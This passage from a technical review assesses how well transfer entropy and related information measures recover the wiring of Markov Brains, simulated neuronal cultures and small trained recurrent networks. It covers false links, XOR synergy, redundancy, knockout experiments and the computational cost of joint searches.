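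For example, suppose that the four combinations of a source and target firing or not firing each occur in 12 of 48 transitions. The target fires next in seven of every 12 cases if the source fired and in five of every 12 if it did not. The standard transfer entropy is 0.02 bits, which would count as a link in the Markov Brain test. By Kirkley's method, the message takes 52.0 bits without the source and 53.3 bits with it. The reduced transfer entropy is therefore −0.03 bits per transition, which is no evidence of a link.

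The choice of test can greatly change the results. Kirkley analyzed a month of hourly air-quality data from 18 stations in Hong Kong and found 93 links using the standard measure with a 5% cutoff, 32 using a stricter cutoff that allows for the number of pairs, and 20 using the reduced measure. Nobody knows the true network, so these numbers don't show which method is most accurate.

These corrections treat a recording as a random sample of a longer process, so none of them fits the Markov Brains exactly. The Brain recordings contain every possible trial once. A positive transfer entropy is therefore an exact property of the Brain's behavior in the task, and further recording would not change it. But the recordings lack variety. A motion detector shows at most 64 of its 65,536 possible states and a sound localizer at most 20, so unconnected neurons can easily follow related patterns.

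Tehrani-Saleh and Adami take the larger number of false alarms in sound localization as evidence that the accuracy of transfer entropy depends strongly on the task. But sound localization supplies less than a third as many transitions, which by itself would probably produce more false alarms. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but scoring the motion detectors again on random sets of five input patterns could. If their false-alarm rate rose to about 18%, the smaller amount of data would be enough to explain the difference.

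### A larger test on simulated neuronal cultures

*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, a study of simulated neuronal cultures, suggests that more data does not solve the whole problem. Each culture had 512 neurons in 64 small modules, with 80% of the neurons exciting their targets and 20% inhibiting them. The researchers grew the connections by simulating axons with average lengths from 0.3 to 3 mm. About 1–4% of the possible links existed, similar to the proportion in the Markov Brains. The researchers simulated 200 seconds of activity for each of many combinations of background noise and excitatory strength, then inferred the links using generalized transfer entropy, a variant for spiking neurons.

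Tehrani-Saleh and Adami set thresholds relative to all the scores in a network. At *z* = 2, for example, they kept a link only if its score was at least two standard deviations above the network's average. The table shows the best hit rate and the best precision they found at each threshold. The two values in a row may come from different levels of noise and excitation.

| Average axon length | Hit rate at *z* = 1, 2, 3 | Precision at *z* = 1, 2, 3 |
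|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 90%, 84%, 74% | 16%, 30%, 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 87%, 76%, 62% | 19%, 34%, 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 77%, 60%, 43% | 23%, 39%, 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 66%, 44%, 26% | 22%, 36%, 48% |

Stricter thresholds removed more false links than real ones, but even at *z* = 3, at best about half of the reported links were real. With the longest axons, that threshold also missed at least 74% of the real links. Researchers use similar thresholds to learn how networks are wired. *Modular architecture confers robustness to damage and facilitates recovery*, for example, infers connections from 15-minute spike trains with a threshold of *z* = 2. In the simulated cultures, at least 61% of the links reported at that threshold were false. This figure may not apply to other networks, but such a threshold only selects the highest scores and does not test whether they differ from chance.

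Accuracy also depended on the neurons' activity. The overall balance of hit rate and precision was best when activity fell between mostly random noise and bursts in which most of the network fired together. During such bursts, direct and indirect influences are hard to tell apart. Longer axons lowered the hit rate, and the researchers suggest this is because longer axons create more indirect routes between neurons. Generalized transfer entropy scores one pair at a time, so it cannot check whether a signal reached the target through a third neuron.

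## Choosing a method when neurons act jointly

To find out whether a signal reached its target through a third neuron, a researcher has to analyze at least three neurons together. Detecting XOR logic also requires this, because neither source alone gives any information about the target. Several methods can analyze neurons jointly, but they need more data and computing time as they examine more combinations of neurons.

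### Multivariate transfer entropy

Multivariate transfer entropy is used to find the set of sources that together best predict a target. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that builds this set one source at a time. It starts with the parts of the target's own past that help predict its next state. It then calculates how much each candidate source would add to the prediction, and accepts the best one if its contribution is statistically significant. It repeats this step, treating the accepted sources as known, until no candidate adds a significant amount. Finally, it drops any source that later additions have made unnecessary and tests the whole set together.

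With many candidates, the best one often looks good by chance. The algorithm therefore shuffles all the candidates many times and compares the best real value with the best shuffled value from each round. Novelli and colleagues tested this on simulated random networks of 10 to 100 nodes, with an average of three incoming links per node. With 10,000 time steps of data, the algorithm found over 98% of the real links, and over 98% of the links it reported were real. With shorter recordings it missed more links, but the ones it reported were just as likely to be real.

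Pairwise transfer entropy doesn't improve with data in the same way. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, compared the two approaches on simulated networks that ranged from regular rings to random wiring. Lengthening the recordings from 1,000 to 10,000 steps increased the share of pairwise links that were false, especially in the regular networks. Indirect influences there produce small but genuine transfer entropies, which become statistically significant in longer recordings. The multivariate method produced few false links at both lengths, but it missed more real links than the pairwise method on short recordings of regular networks.

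A few false links can badly distort the overall picture of a network. In the same simulations, false links created shortcuts that made networks look more tightly connected under the pairwise method than they were. Neuroscientists who want to describe a whole network therefore have a strong reason to prefer the multivariate method if they have enough data. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* extends that method to recordings of exact spike times.

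The step-by-step search can miss a pure XOR pair. When it looks for the first source, it has no other sources to condition on, so it calculates only pairwise transfer entropy. Both XOR inputs score zero, and the search stops before it calculates the conditional transfer entropy of 1 bit that would reveal them. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, point out this weakness in commonly used algorithms. Novelli and colleagues' simulations didn't test for it, because they contained random noise that makes purely joint effects unlikely.

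The search can still succeed if an input to the XOR gate is not equally likely to fire or stay silent. Suppose that *X* fires in a quarter of time steps and *Y* in half. The transfer entropy from *X* to the target is still zero, but from *Y* it is 0.19 bits, because *X* is usually silent and the target then matches *Y*. With enough data, the search will accept *Y*, and *X* then adds the remaining 0.81 bits.

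Starting with pairs of sources instead of single ones would also catch the pure case. In a network of 100 nodes, that requires testing 4,851 pairs for each target instead of 99 single sources. The search could still miss a neuron that fires when an odd number of its three sources fired, because no two of those sources give any information about it without the third.

A researcher who already suspects that a particular pair of neurons acts jointly can treat the pair as a single source. Murphy, Yin and Bassett (2024), in *Which bits went where?*, did this for a simulated XOR circuit and obtained the expected 1 bit of transfer. By training a neural network to compress the sources' past, they also showed that this bit draws on two bits in the sources, one from each.

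### Separating joint from individual information

Partial information decomposition describes joint influence directly, by dividing the information that two inputs give about an output into four parts. Redundant information (*R*) is available from either input, unique information (*U*) from only one of them, and synergistic information (*S*) only from both together. For inputs *X* and *Y* and an output *Z*, the parts are related as follows:

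$$I(X,Y;Z) = R + U_X + U_Y + S$$

$$I(X;Z) = R + U_X \qquad\qquad I(X;Z\mid Y) = U_X + S$$

Conditioning on *Y* removes the redundant information but adds the synergistic information. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, so it is the sum of the source's unique information and the synergy between the source and that past. Transfer entropy is 1 bit both for a neuron that copies a random source, where the bit is all unique, and for a neuron that toggles when the source fires, where it is all synergistic. James and colleagues suggest counting only the unique part as information flow.

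For an XOR gate with two separate sources, the decomposition gives 1 bit of synergy and nothing else. For an AND gate, however, the pairwise value of 0.31 bits equals *R* + *U*, and the conditional value of 0.5 bits equals *U* + *S*. If *U* is zero, there are 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. If *U* is 0.31 bits, there is no redundancy and only 0.19 bits of synergy. Any value of *U* in between also fits, so the method needs an additional definition to give a single answer. When James and colleagues wrote their critique, no definition was widely accepted.

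Bohm and colleagues, a group that includes Adami, object to Williams and Beer's definition because it relies on specific information. This measure keeps every part from being negative but is not additive, so the information gained in two steps need not equal the information gained all at once. Bohm and colleagues prefer to accept negative co-information and interpret it as encryption. Their objection applies to one way of determining the split, and it matters for gates like AND. For XOR, the equations above determine the split if no part can be negative. The pairwise values are zero, so *R* and *U* must be zero and the whole bit must be synergy.

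Kořenek and colleagues take a different approach, which they first proposed in 2024. Their optimally conditioned transfer entropy is the smallest amount of information that a source, or a set of sources, gives about the target, whichever other sources are already known:

$$OCTE_{A\to Z} = \min_{S}\, I(A;Z\mid S)$$

Here *A* is the source or set of sources being tested, and *S* can be any selection of the other sources, including none. If *X* affects *Z* only through a relay, knowing the relay brings the value to zero, which rules out a direct link. For XOR, each input has a value of zero because it gives no information when nothing else is known, but the two inputs as a set have a value of 1 bit. The result is a single "hyperlink" from the pair to the target, and no link from either input alone.

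Kořenek and colleagues tried this on a detailed simulation of a human neuron whose dendrite, one of its input branches, computes XOR. The dendrite's electrical spikes are large if one of two input pathways is active but not if both are. Neither pathway alone gave significant information about the spikes, but together they gave 0.46 bits. In a second version of the simulation, the pathways also gave information about firing in the cell body, but they added none once the dendrite's activity was known. The method therefore correctly identified the dendrite as a relay.

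It is debatable whether the single links should disappear. Changing either input to an XOR gate always changes the output if the other input stays fixed, which is why Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's influence map includes both links. The new measure also depends on how often the inputs fire. If one XOR input fires in 80% of time steps and the other in 50%, the second input gets a single link of 0.28 bits, although the gate hasn't changed. The measure describes how information is arranged in a particular set of recordings, so it can't replace a wiring diagram.

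An exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation. For a target with 16 possible sources, there are about 43 million ways to choose a set to test and a set of others to treat as known. Kořenek and colleagues say that larger systems will need approximate step-by-step searches, but a search that begins with single sources would bring back the problem with XOR.

### Fragmentation analysis

Bohm and colleagues' fragmentation analysis looks for the smallest set of neurons whose present state removes all uncertainty about a target's next state. It tests single neurons, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on. The size of that smallest set is the target's fragmentation. A neuron that copies another has a fragmentation of 1, and the output of an XOR gate with random inputs has a fragmentation of 2. Because the search goes on to test pairs even when each neuron scores zero on its own, it can't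 miss an XOR pair in the way that multivariate transfer entropy can.

Bohm and colleagues applied this method to the XOR delay circuit described earlier. The Brain had to repeat each random input bit on five output neurons, after delays of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps. Two memory neurons, *m2* and *m7*, together predicted the last output, *o5*, but neither gave any information about it alone. The researchers followed the predictions back in time to find out how the circuit worked. In the table, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are successive bits of the signal as they reach a third memory neuron, *m6*.

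| Step | *m6* | *m2* | *m7* | *o5* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | | | |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | | |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* | |
| 4 | *d* | *c* | *b* XOR *c* | *a* |

At every step, *m2* copies *m6*, while *m7* takes the XOR of *m2* and *m6*. By step 3, *m7* holds *a* encrypted with *b*, and *m2* holds the key, *b*. The output neuron XORs them, and since *b* XOR *b* is always 0, this leaves only *a*, delayed by three steps.

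Pairwise transfer entropy would detect only one of the five links in this circuit, the copying from *m6* to *m2*. The other four go through XOR, so their pairwise transfer entropy is zero. If the recording included all the outputs, the pairwise method would also report a false link from the fourth output to the fifth. The fourth output shows each bit after seven steps and the fifth after eight, so the fourth perfectly predicts the fifth. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit, even though no gate in these Brains can read an output neuron. Multivariate transfer entropy would report the same false link. Its search would select the fourth output first and then stop without finding *m2* or *m7*, because no uncertainty would remain.

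Fragmentation analysis avoids this error only because Bohm and colleagues excluded the outputs from the possible predictors. It still relies on prediction, and two different sets of neurons may predict the same target equally well. In a Brain that had evolved to catch falling blocks, one memory neuron had two such sets of three neurons, which differed in only one neuron. The wiring allowed either set, so Bohm and colleagues marked the two links as doubtful. A researcher who didn't know the wiring would have more of these ambiguities to resolve.

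The number of sets doubles with every added neuron. Thirteen neurons give 8,192 sets, counting the empty one, and 30 give more than a billion. Bohm and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to small networks. It also requires simultaneous recordings of every neuron.

Short recordings are also a problem because a group of four on-off neurons has 16 possible states, so it could give each of the 15 transitions in a sound localizer's recording a different label. It would then predict every neuron in the Brain perfectly, whether or not it had any influence. The method therefore suits the memory task, with its long random inputs, much better than the recordings that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used.

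### Transfer entropy in trained networks

Markov Brains are made of logic gates, but most artificial neural networks add up weighted inputs. In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) tested whether transfer entropy could identify the important connections in such networks. They used recurrent networks, which have memory because they feed their state back into themselves. Each had 16 recurrent nodes and learned to classify blocks by size, position and brightness. Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks by simulated evolution and 50 by backpropagation, the standard method, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. All 100 classified every block correctly.

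Tehrani-Saleh and Adami measured a connection's importance by adding increasing amounts of noise to its weight and recording how much the network's performance fell. In earlier work, they had found no correlation between a connection's importance and the transfer entropy from one node to another. Joint coding could have explained that result, so they calculated the transfer entropy from sets of one to 15 nodes to a single target, and found no correlation for any set size.

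This doesn't rule out a relationship, particularly for the larger sets. Fifteen on-off nodes have 32,768 possible states, but the networks received only 24 input sequences of four steps each, giving fewer than 100 transitions. A large set probably has a different state at nearly every transition, which would let it predict the target well regardless of how important its connections are.

Hintze and Adami suggested that XOR-like coding plays no role in such networks, presumably because the networks have difficulty computing XOR. A node that only adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold can't compute XOR in one step, though several nodes can do it in two. The suggestion is plausible, but they didn't search for encrypted pairs directly. They based it on the observation that groups of neurons in monkeys' brains lose information gradually as researchers remove neurons from the analysis,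 whereas encrypted information would disappear suddenly. The gradual loss is evidence of redundancy in those groups, but it provides little evidence about whether some nodes in an artificial network act jointly.

They also described the 2020 result too favorably. They said Tehrani-Saleh and Adami had found that the maps of wiring and transfer entropy were similar, but didn't mention that false alarms had far outnumbered hits in both tasks.

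### Relay information

Soon afterward, Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, turned from the links between nodes to the nodes themselves. They wanted to know which hidden nodes pass on the information that a network uses for its answer. They divided the hidden nodes into a set *Y<sub>R</sub>* and the remaining nodes *Y*<sub>0</sub>, and defined the relay information of the set as

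$$I_R = I(X_{in} : X_{out} : Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

This is the information that the input, the output and the set share, given the state of the remaining nodes. A node that copies a relay without affecting the output therefore adds no shared information.

To test the measure on a network whose parts had known functions, they trained ten small networks, each with two hidden nodes, to recognize one handwritten digit each, and joined them into a single classifier with 20 hidden nodes. The correct answer for each digit was therefore the pair of hidden nodes from its own small network. The method identified the correct pairs, apart from some noise. In an ordinary network of the same size trained on all ten digits together, it found information about each digit spread over many nodes.

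With 20 nodes, testing every possible subset took about 24 hours on a desktop computer, while Hintze and Adami's search took about 30 seconds. Their search starts with all the nodes and repeatedly drops the one whose removal loses the least information, so it needs only 210 calculations instead of about a million. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible subsets contained more information than the ones it found.

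Searching backward also solves the XOR problem. If two nodes together hold an encrypted bit, removing either one loses the whole bit, so the search keeps both for as long as it can. But it has trouble with redundancy. If two nodes are copies of each other, removing either one loses no information, so both look unimportant until one is removed. The search then has to keep the other, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

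In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) applied relay information to networks with memory. They compared plain recurrent networks with LSTMs and GRUs, which have built-in controls over what to store and erase. Each network had 12 recurrent nodes and had to remember three facts, such as the size, direction and brightness of a moving block, and report them after a delay. They calculated the relay information separately for each time step after the inputs ended.

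When they set the nodes that relayed one fact to zero, the network's accuracy fell more for that fact than for the other two. They also found that the information could move between nodes. In LSTMs and GRUs, it settled into particular nodes after about three steps. In plain recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it kept moving, but training with varying delays made it stay in place more. Different nodes may therefore store a fact at different steps, and an analysis that pools all the time steps, as Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's did, would hide those changes.

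These tests are encouraging, but the networks had at most 20 hidden nodes. Hintze and Adami estimated in 2023 that their search could handle 1,000 nodes in a day. Relay information can't replace transfer entropy for mapping a circuit, because it shows which nodes carry information about a task but not which nodes they received it from.

### Interpreting missing links, false links and knockouts

A neuron can matter even if the analysis finds no pairwise link from it. In the delay circuit, *m2* and *m7* have no measurable pairwise effect on the output, but the output depends entirely on them. The analysis can also report a link where no connection exists, as with the two output neurons in the same Brain. A researcher who can intervene in the network may want to settle such cases by disabling neurons, but the results of these knockouts can also be misleading.

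The main difficulty is redundancy, as with the backup gates that a one-at-a-time knockout test can miss in a Markov Brain. If two neurons carry the same random signal and feed an OR gate, silencing either one changes nothing. An XOR gate with two independent random inputs gives the opposite results on every test:

| Test | Two copies into OR | Two random inputs into XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise TE from each source | 1 bit | 0 bits |
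| Conditional TE from each source | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Silencing one source | No effect | Output wrong half the time |

Together, these tests can distinguish redundancy from joint action, which none of them can do reliably alone. The researcher also has to silence two redundant neurons at once to see that the circuit needs at least one of them.

The result also depends on how a neuron is disabled. Hintze and Adami give the example of a node whose value is always 1. Forcing it to 1 has no effect, which makes it look useless, while forcing it to −1 may disrupt the whole network. They set nodes to 0, which they considered closest to removing them, but acknowledged that this could also have unwanted effects. Replacing a node's value with random noise has a similar drawback, because this can disturb the output even if the node carries no information.
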